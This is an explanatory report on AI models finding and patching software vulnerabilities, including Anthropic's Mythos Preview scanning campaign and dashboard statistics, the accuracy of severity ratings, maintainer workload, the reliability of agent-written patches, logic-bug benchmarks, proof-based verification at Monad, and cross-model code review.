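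Early results were mixed. In 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory-safety bug in SQLite, a widely used database, before the faulty code reached an official release. In 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for AI systems that find and repair vulnerabilities by themselves. Meanwhile, people were sending open-source projects AI-written reports of bugs that didn't exist, often in the hope of a reward. The projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, had to read every report. In January 2026 curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports because so many were worthless, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

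The reports then improved quickly. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation calls the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling", but says Anthropic's were as good as reports from people and sometimes better. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that since the spring of 2026 maintainers have struggled more with the number of genuine findings than with false ones.

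### How a candidate becomes a patch

Robinson dates the change to Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally, because the company had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

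Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how the search works, and Anthropic (2026) describes the later stages on a public dashboard:

1. Claude rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a vulnerability. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes data from the internet might get a 5.
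2. Many copies of Mythos Preview work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated ones. Each copy reads the code, thinks of a possible vulnerability and runs the program to test the idea.
3. Another copy reads the resulting reports and filters out bugs that are real but unimportant.
4. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem, assesses how severe it is and, if it is real, writes a report for the maintainers.
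5. The maintainers decide whether to fix the bug, then write and release a patch.
6. Users install the new version.

Some maintainers prefer to receive findings without waiting for step 4. Anthropic sends these directly and warns that they may include false positives.

The search is fairly cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They turned up a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash the computer over a network, and several dozen other findings. In the video library FFmpeg, the model found a bug that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. FFmpeg used one number to mark positions that belonged to no part of the picture, but in a very unusual file a real part could have the same number. Ordinary videos never come close to this, so the random changes fuzzers make to them are unlikely to produce it.

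Validation takes much more human time, though some bugs are easier to confirm than others. AddressSanitizer, one of the tools used to test lean-zip, detects memory errors automatically. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an older model had found in Firefox, all of them were real. Tools like AddressSanitizer can't detect a missing permission check, because somebody has to know who should have permission.

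### The backlog at each stage

The table compares the dashboard's first published counts with those of 2 November, which also include findings by other Claude models. The first counts include a breakdown of the reports from The Decoder.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8% of candidates) |
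| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (90.9% of those reported) | 3,635 (71.5% of those reported) |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6.1% of those reported) | 629 (12.4% of those reported) |

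News reports give different numbers of projects because they count different things. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 projects by May but had sent reports to only 281 of them. By November, 680 projects had received reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) calls the reported vulnerabilities "disclosed", meaning that Anthropic has told the maintainers, not that it has told the public.

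The outside firms more than tripled their total reviews between May and November, but the number of candidates they hadn't reviewed still grew by half, from 21,119 to 31,590. Much of this growth came in October. Early that month, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported just over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, there were almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

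A second queue forms after review. By November, the firms had confirmed 4,147 findings but not reported them to maintainers. Some were duplicates or not worth reporting, but Anthropic says many are waiting because nobody has had time to report them. A third queue consists of bugs that maintainers have been told about but, as far as Anthropic knows, have not fixed. It nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

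In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were recent, some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, and the maintainers were already overloaded. The first reason can't explain much of the November figure. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 vulnerabilities reported by May, they would cover only 39% of those vulnerabilities after more than five months. Unannounced fixes could account for some of the rest, but nobody knows how many there are.

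### What the confirmation rate leaves out

The 90.8% confirmation rate in May applies only to the candidates the firms reviewed, which were not a random sample. Echo, a software supply-chain company, makes this point in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and Anthropic's figures support it. Mythos Preview had rated 27% of all candidates as high or critical in severity, but roughly nine in ten of those reviewed had such a rating. The firms had reviewed only about 1% of the lower-rated candidates.

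If *q* is the share of the 21,119 unreviewed candidates that are real, the share of all candidates that are real is

(1,726 + 21,119*q*) ÷ 23,019.

This comes to 90% if *q* is 90%, 53% if *q* is 50%, and 17% if *q* is 10%. The reviews up to May are compatible with all three values of *q*.

A confirmed finding isn't always useful either. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker can reach the code. In a smaller test, penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, examined 97 serious findings from an early version of a new Anthropic scanner. They judged that 85 were suitable for disclosure, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid. By the dashboard's definition, 99% of these findings were real, but only 88% were worth sending to a maintainer.

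Maintainers may also disagree with the model about what counts as a vulnerability. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), that Mythos Preview had reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. His team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives about limitations that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was a bug with no effect on security. Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why people who know the program need to review the reports.

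The confirmation rate doesn't measure how many bugs the model missed. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities and the model reports ten, of which nine are real. The confirmation rate is 90%, but 91 vulnerabilities are missing from the reports. To measure misses, researchers need programs whose bugs they already know. In real software, finding many bugs may mean that there are many more. The dashboard lists 13 public vulnerability records for wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. One of those bugs let attackers forge website certificates. Nobody can tell from the list whether wolfSSL has other vulnerabilities, whereas a proof of memory safety would at least rule out every memory-safety bug.

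### How severe the bugs were

Maintainers with more reports than they can handle need to know which to fix first. Echo compared Mythos Preview's severity ratings with later ones by maintainers and independent assessors for 27 vulnerabilities that had public records:

| | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Maintainers and independent assessors | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

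Only one of the eight Critical ratings held. In total, 14 of the 27 ratings changed, and 13 of those had been too high.

One of the eight was in Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running tasks. The model reported that an attacker could control other users' tasks, and rated this Critical. The maintainers rated it Low, because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. The model was right about what the code allowed, but the severity depended on how likely an attacker was to have that credential. That is a question about the threat model, like whether read_u32 needed a length check, and it can't be settled from the code alone.

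In April, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 findings and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of cases. But in a larger set of reviews in May, reviewers agreed that 62.4% of the findings rated high or critical were that serious. In September, Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The contractors may have judged severity more like Claude because they also worked from the code and the report, without a maintainer's knowledge of how people use the program. The three comparisons also cover different findings, so the gap may have other causes.

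### Missing baselines and outside checks

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticised Anthropic's original announcement for giving no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She also argued that withholding the model made it harder for experts to check Anthropic's claims.

The dashboard partly answers the first criticism. Its figures imply that 9.2% of the reviewed findings were false in May and 5.8% in November, but it gives no such rate for the unreviewed ones. Anthropic also publishes a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint, so it can't change a finding unnoticed. Others can also use the details to test whether the bug is real, which a matching fingerprint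 doesn't show.

Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, compared the dashboard with the ledger and found that the dashboard listed 421 patches while the ledger listed only 202. Delay may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic withholds a finding's details until its disclosure period ends. Garrity also doubted the confirmation rate because the ledger had more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. That is weak evidence of false positives, as Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new one. But in November Anthropic lowered its totals for reported and acknowledged findings after discovering that many of its reports duplicated others it had sent, so some maintainers had spent time on the same bug twice.

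Khlaaf's point about baselines is harder to settle with these figures, because the dashboard doesn't show how many of the same bugs a fuzzer or a rival model would have found. Carlini and colleagues do compare Mythos Preview with Anthropic's older models. On about 7,000 entry points from OSS-Fuzz, it caused 595 crashes of the two mildest types, against 250 to 275 for each of two older models. It also took full control of ten programs, which neither older model did. This is good evidence of progress at Anthropic but little evidence of how Mythos Preview compares with other companies' tools. According to Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic*, Stenberg sees no evidence that Mythos Preview finds markedly more problems than earlier tools.

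Other systems can also produce findings on this scale. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes NOVA, a Palo Alto Networks system that reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. About 92% were of kinds that fuzzers rarely find, such as missing permission checks. The company says NOVA validated every finding, but it has not named any of the affected projects, so outsiders know even less about NOVA's accuracy than about Mythos Preview's.

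### Who has time to fix the bugs

According to Anthropic, Firefox's developer, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, nearly three times the 97 patches that Anthropic knew of in May across all the projects it had sent reports to. Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code, can judge a report without an outside firm, and can release the fix themselves. Anthropic doesn't mention how many findings Mozilla rejected, so the 271 fixes are evidence of what a well-staffed team can do with the model's reports, but not of how accurate the reports were.

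Other organisations with their own engineers also patched vulnerabilities quickly. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 using a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

Several open-source maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks, but that average probably leaves out bugs still waiting for a patch. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs they knew about at the time, so the typical wait is likely much longer.

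Project Glasswing's funding went mainly to finding vulnerabilities. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its models and donated $4 million to open-source organisations. The credits can also pay for writing patches, but they don't pay maintainers to review them. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that efforts to find vulnerabilities are likely to fail if they ignore open-source projects' ability to respond.

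Since June, several programmes have tried to provide that help. Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, in which companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI share a team that helps fix and disclose vulnerabilities in critical open-source software. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review AI findings before maintainers see them and help write the patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's engineers had filed 51 public issues in the programme, 19 of which (37%) already had a fix. That share is much higher than the one on Anthropic's dashboard, but it is based on few issues and excludes those reported privately.

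Anthropic also changed its own process in October, when it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports to participating projects without outside review. Carlini and colleagues had warned in April that the number of findings might eventually force the company to relax its requirement for human review. With OSS Scanner, maintainers don't have to wait for a security firm to check the reports, but they must do that work themselves, so Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with serious reports. It could make those teams' projects safer, but it does little for a project run by a single overworked volunteer.

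Releasing a patch doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to see where the bug was, which is much easier than finding it from scratch. Xu Zou of Palo Alto Networks puts the average time to install a patch at 55 days. If a model helps maintainers write patches faster but users don't install them faster, attackers get more clues to bugs they can still exploit.

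### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

If AI could write reliable patches, maintainers would have less to do. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence on how reliable AI-written patches are. The team, based at Georgia Tech, took 63 crashes from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and gave each one to ten combinations of coding agent and language model, all current in February 2026. The crashes were caused by vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in 24 open-source projects.

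An agent received the code, the input that crashed it, and a record of the crash. It had up to three attempts to write a patch. After each attempt, an automatic check compiled the program, ran the project's tests, and reran the crashing input. The researchers then reviewed the patches by hand.

The best combinations correctly patched about 45 of the 63 crashes (71%), and the weakest about 36 (57%). A year earlier, an agent with an older model had correctly patched 33. Depending on the combination, 20–40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong.

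The researchers examined 145 such patches and sorted their faults into overlapping groups. The most common fault, in 55 cases, was that the patch stopped the crash but also changed the program's intended behavior. For example, some agents added a necessary check but made the function return early, skipping the rest of its work. In 38 cases, the patch hid the symptom and left the cause in place, for example by enlarging a buffer when the mistake was in calculating how much to write. In 28 cases, the agent added a check that was too weak or left out one that the program needed.

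An agent that chose among patches from three different agents usually did at least as well as the best of those three, perhaps because an unnecessarily complicated patch stands out beside a simple one. Comparing more than three patches did not reliably improve the results. The team ran each combination only once, and the planted bugs were not chosen to be especially hard to fix, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other software. Models released since February may do better.

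A no-crash proof, like those Claude wrote for the open-source libraries it repaired, could catch some of the wrong patches. If a patch stops one crashing input but leaves another, no such proof exists, so trying to write one should expose many of the hidden causes and weak checks. It wouldn't expose a function that returns early and skips its work. To catch that kind of wrong patch, which is the most common, a maintainer would still need good tests, a fuller specification or enough time to read the code.

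## Automated review compared with proof for finding logic bugs

An AI reviewer might catch the faulty patches that a no-crash proof can't, but it will also miss some bugs. To find out how many, Anthropic tested its models on logic bugs that people had already found and fixed. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, December 2026) compares four ways of using a language model to find such bugs and concludes that the simplest worked best. In the title, "oracle" means a way of recognising a wrong result.

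### Four methods on 21 known bugs

The 21 bugs became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. In each trial, the model received the source code from before the repair and looked for an input that would trigger the bug. The methods were:

- agentic code review, in which the model reads the code, forms ideas about which rules it might break, and tests them;
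- informal correctness proofs, in which the model tries to argue that the code is correct, and a step it can't justify points to a possible bug (no proof checker is involved);
- fuzzing with the model's help;
- symbolic execution directed by the model, in which an engine runs the program on symbols such as *x* instead of actual values and works out which values of *x* would lead to each part of the code.

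The researchers ran every submitted input through the program as it was before and after the repair. For example, if a database query returned 12 rows before the repair and 11 after, the input had triggered the bug. The model never saw the repair and received no score until the run was over. It had three runs for each bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run, and only one run had to succeed.

In the "blind" trials, the model had to work out for itself which invariant the code was supposed to keep. In the "informed" trials, the researchers told it. Help Net Security gives these results for Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview:

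| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found when told the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of which the engine confirmed |

An input can trigger a bug by luck, but the researchers assumed that successful inputs reflected correct reasoning. The failure of fuzzing supports this assumption, since fuzzing is the method most likely to succeed by chance. However, the scores don't measure false alarms. A model that submitted one correct input and 999 harmless ones would get full credit, but a maintainer would have to check all 1,000.

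Other researchers have had much more success with fuzzing. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, a system in which a language model writes the invariants into the program as assertions. A fuzzer then favours inputs that come closer to violating one. On two benchmarks, one from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and the other from a public database of vulnerabilities, Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading AI agents. This result may differ from the earlier one because the bugs were different, or because Code-Augur guides the fuzzer towards a particular assertion.

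### What knowing the invariant changed

With agentic review, Mythos 5 missed 10 of the 21 bugs when it wasn't told the invariant, even with three attempts at each, and only one when it was. It could nearly always find a way to break a stated rule. The hard part was working out the rule, and the researchers name "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a continuing challenge.

This is good evidence that writing down invariants is worthwhile even if nobody proves anything about them. But the informed scores are closer to a best case than to what an ordinary specification would achieve, because the researchers supplied the invariant that the bug violated. A developer whose specification contains 200 invariants doesn't know which of them the code breaks, if any, so the model would have to check all 200. The specification may also leave out the one that the bug violates.

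Informal proofs did slightly better than review when the model knew the invariant and slightly worse when it didn't, though the differences were only one and three bugs, respectively. A plausible reason is that a proof needs a statement to prove, and a model that doesn't know the invariant may take one from the faulty code, as GPT-5.5 did when it copied a program's formula into the specification.

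A model can also infer a rule that nobody intended. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent read the code and documentation of more than 100 Python packages, propose properties that should hold, and test them on generated inputs with the testing library Hypothesis. The agent noticed that a function in the numerical library NumPy for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, although the distribution contains only positive ones. The maintainers accepted a fix.

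In python-dateutil, a library for working with dates, the agent assumed that a function that calculates the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. For certain input years, it returned another day, but the maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar. Maaz and colleagues concede that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is correct.

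They also measured false alarms, which Anthropic's benchmark did not. They examined 50 of the 984 reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked all the reports, and 86% of the highest-scoring ones were valid. These figures come from 2025 models, so the share of valid reports may be higher now.

### Newer models and memorised bugs

The researchers repeated the blind agentic review with nine Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The best model still missed six, or 29%. The share of bugs missed can't be calculated from only a count of bugs found, such as the one from the Mythos Preview scan.

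Some of the improvement could come from memory, because all 21 bugs were public and their descriptions may have been in the training data. To test this, the researchers asked each model about the real bugs and some invented ones without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none of the real bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to recall three, but it claimed to recall invented bugs about as often. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, and at most one of the 11 disclosed after that.

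No model recognised nine of the bugs, so these give the fairest comparison:

| Model | All 21 bugs | The 9 that no model recognised | The other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Mythos 5.2 found 83% of the bugs that at least one model recognised but only five of the nine (56%) that none did, so memory may have helped. However, Opus 4.5 recognised none of the bugs and also did worse on these nine than on the rest, which suggests that they were harder to find. The improvement from zero to five on these nine is probably real, though its size is uncertain with so few bugs. Mythos 5.2's 44% miss rate on them is a better guide to its performance on unpublished bugs than its overall miss rate of 29%.

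Even that may be too optimistic. People had already found all 21 bugs, and undiscovered bugs may be harder to find. The four projects are also libraries that process data, so the results may not apply to software such as permission systems, where the intended rules depend more on what an organisation wants.

The runs also turned up 316 bugs outside the benchmark, all in older versions of the projects. A language model checked them and removed duplicates. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. An old method for counting frogs in a pond gives a rough idea of what these numbers mean. Category Labs, a company that develops blockchain software, describes how people have applied it to bugs. If two independent searches find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> bugs, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

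*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> ÷ *m*.

For example, if people find 60 bugs, a model finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100. People have then found about 60% of all the bugs, the same as the share of the model's finds that they already knew about (30 of 50). In Anthropic's runs, people already knew about 189 of the model's 316 finds, also about 60%. If the searches were independent, this would suggest that 40% of the bugs in that code were unknown to its maintainers. The true figure is probably higher, because easy bugs tend to appear on both lists and a model may repeat published bugs from its training data.

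### Flaws in software that enforces security

Anthropic also used the two better methods on software that other programs depend on for security. Agentic review found the flaw in Caliptra's firmware updates and another in macOS that could give an ordinary user full control of the computer. Both had patches by the time Anthropic published its results.

Informal proofs revealed more than 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier, Linux's automatic safety check on programs that users load into its kernel. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes these as soundness bugs, which would mean that the check can accept unsafe programs as well as reject some safe ones.

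The same method found several dozen problems in the compiler for Rust, a programming language valued mainly because its compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. Programmers can turn off some of these checks by marking code as "unsafe", but code without that mark should never read memory that the program has already released. One of Claude's examples read released memory without the mark, and the compiler accepted it. According to Faisal, the fault was more than seven years old. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who is not a Rust expert, had Rust developers confirm it before he reported it. Other candidates were still waiting to be confirmed.

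Both targets suited informal proofs because their intended guarantees are well known. The eBPF verifier should never accept an unsafe program, and the Rust compiler should never accept code that misuses memory unless it is marked `unsafe`. Claude did not have to guess these rules, so the searches resembled the informed trials more than the blind ones.

### Bugs in Monad that ordinary review missed

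Category Labs compared review with formal proof on its own software, which computers run to take part in a blockchain called Monad. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that nobody can reverse once the network accepts them. The company reported the comparison itself, partly to recruit verification engineers, but its report links to the chat logs of most of the trials.

Monad gains speed by agreeing on the order of transactions before carrying them out. It therefore has to accept each transaction based on the sender's balance from a few blocks earlier. If the sender has spent the money since then, they can't pay the transaction's fee, and as of June 2026 that would halt the chain. To prevent this, Monad reserves 10 MON, its currency, in each account for fees. With a few exceptions, it cancels any transaction that would use the reserve for something else.

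The first design checked only the balance of the person who sent the transaction. This could go wrong as follows:

1. Alice authorises a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, to spend from her account.
2. The network accepts a transaction from Alice because she appears to have enough for the fee.
3. A transaction from Bob comes first, and it causes the smart contract to move all of Alice's money elsewhere.
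4. Monad checks Bob's balance, finds nothing wrong and lets his transaction stand.
5. Alice's transaction is next, and she can't pay the fee.

Category Labs found the mistake in 2025, before anyone had written the code, while trying to prove in Rocq that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. The fix was to check every account whose balance had changed, except smart contract accounts. The proof took four person-weeks of manual work. In June 2026, the company gave the original design document to Claude Opus 4.8, which missed the mistake but found another, arguably subtler one. Category Labs admits that the first mistake was simple and that careful review or testing might have caught it.

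A second bug was in a plan to let people change the size of their reserve. For a short period after someone had increased it, the network could accept a transaction that was unable to pay. Here the results varied by model:

| Model | Review of the design document | Work with a Rocq proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Not tried | Found the bug when asked for a counterexample, after proving a design of its own |
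| GPT-5.4 | Found the bug | Not tried |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Missed it | Found it while attempting a proof |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missed it and reported bugs that did not exist | Found it after reading an older proof |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Found the bug | Not tried |

Newer models could apparently find the bug by reading the code, while earlier models had found it only with a proof. Category Labs warns that there were too few trials for firm conclusions and that its earlier discussions of the bug may have been in the newer models' training data.

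### From Monad's model to its C++ code

The proof about fees covered a mathematical model of the checks, and the C++ code programmers later wrote did not quite match it. Monad runs many transactions in parallel, each based on a guess about the balances that earlier ones will leave. It records what each result depended on and repeats the transaction if the guess was wrong. The new reserve check failed to record that it depended on a balance, so Monad could keep a result based on an outdated balance. A computer on Monad's test network crashed when a transaction couldn't pay its fee, and the company fixed the bug long before the public launch.

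In this case the crash revealed the bug, not a proof. Category Labs later proved that the C++ function is equivalent to the model, and says that doing this proof first would have caught the mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the bug in repeated trials with the faulty code and the design document. When the company supplied a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch, Claude missed the bug again and produced a bogus argument. It found the bug only when the company asked for a counterexample to the specification.

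That is the pattern from Anthropic's informed trials on a real program, but the wording of the request also matters. Category Labs has seen agents spend days trying to prove a false statement and then find a counterexample as soon as someone asked for one. It now writes the specification first, asks for counterexamples, repairs the design, asks again, and only then starts on a proof.

Another proof about C++ code exposed a different kind of bug. A function read 64 bytes starting from a 32-byte array, relying on the next array always being directly after it in memory. The right bytes were there, but the C++ standard doesn't allow a program to reach them this way, so a compiler may assume that no program does. In a small demonstration of the same mistake, the compiled program reported a value of 123 after overwriting it with 0. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the bug in the real function even though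 the company had asked it to look for behaviour the standard leaves undefined. It did find a bug in an unrelated function that nobody had verified.

Category Labs chose mostly bugs that its proof work had found or could have found, so its examples can't show how often review finds bugs that proof misses. The proofs also leave gaps. They assume seven facts about how Monad carries out transactions, and they depend on a tool that translates C++ into Rocq. The half of the reserve mechanism that decides which transactions to accept is in Rust and has no proof yet. An internal review found that Monad was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. This did not violate the theorem, because a cancelled transaction can still pay its fee.

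### A specification that can be run

One method between ordinary review and full proof is to have an agent write a specification and test the program against it. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (Katsura, Memarian and Sewell, 2026) describes work at the University of Cambridge that applied this method to pKVM, a hypervisor that Android uses to protect virtual machines from one another. An agent based on OpenAI's Codex wrote and refined specifications in C, the language the hypervisor is written in. These specifications are executable, so a computer can check the hypervisor's behavior against them.

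The agent found four substantial, previously unknown bugs. Some broke the rules about which part of the system owns each block of memory, and some could leak a virtual machine's data or corrupt the hypervisor's own memory. The work took less than a month of human time and a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Every bug that the agent called serious was real. That is a much better record on false alarms than the 56% in the Python study, though it rests on only a few bugs and excludes any that the agent considered less serious. The researchers built on an existing framework of specifications, call the results preliminary, and can't tell how many bugs the agent missed.

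### Whether an AI reviewer shares the author's errors

In many projects, one copy of a language model now writes the code and another reviews it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this review adds little when there is no outside specification. Both copies learned from the same data and may miss the same bugs, and the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. A second reviewer, like a second proof checker, helps much more if it doesn't share the first one's faults.

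*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested automated review on 116 programming contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, then reviewed and revised both its own solutions and the other model's without running any code. Solutions counted as correct if they passed hidden tests.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions repaired | Solutions broken |
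|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |

If models were especially bad at spotting their own mistakes, another model should repair more of them. Claude got ten problems wrong, and GPT-5.5 repaired three, no more than Claude did. GPT-5.5 got 33 wrong and repaired 21 of them, while Claude repaired 26. Claude may have this small advantage simply because it was better at these problems. An outside reviewer can also break working code, as GPT-5.5 did with 13 of Claude's correct solutions. Ten mistakes are too few to rule out shared blind spots, and contest problems come with a clear statement of what the program should do, which most software lacks.

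*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 planted errors. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. When the same model reviewed a piece twice in separate sessions, 52% of the errors found by either session were found by both. For two different models, the overlap was 37–46%. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude.

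This suggests that different models notice somewhat different things. In *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare similarly reports that each model it tries finds a different share of the bugs in the same code, but it gives no figures. However, the mixed pair in Song's experiment was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer. The errors were also planted, so the experiment couldn't test whether Claude overlooks the kinds of mistake it makes itself. Song was the only author and could not verify the records of most of Claude's reviews. Song also cites a study of over 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025). When two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in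 common, so choosing a reviewer from another company may help less as models improve.

The question a reviewer is asked may matter more than which company trained it. In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a blogger had five models write code for ten common ways online services fail, then review their own work. The models caught the critical problem 13% of the time. In one case, a program that had lost contact with a payment service waited one second before retrying, then two, then four. The models approved this, although thousands of copies of the program would retry at the same moments and could keep the service from recovering. When the blogger asked what would happen if 1,000 clients did this at once, every model explained the problem and suggested random waiting times. With direct questions like this, the models caught the failures every time. The blogger did not test reviewers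 from other companies, and a question about 1,000 clients gives away much of the answer. But someone who knows which failures matter can write such questions once, as a specification, and use them to check every later version of the code.
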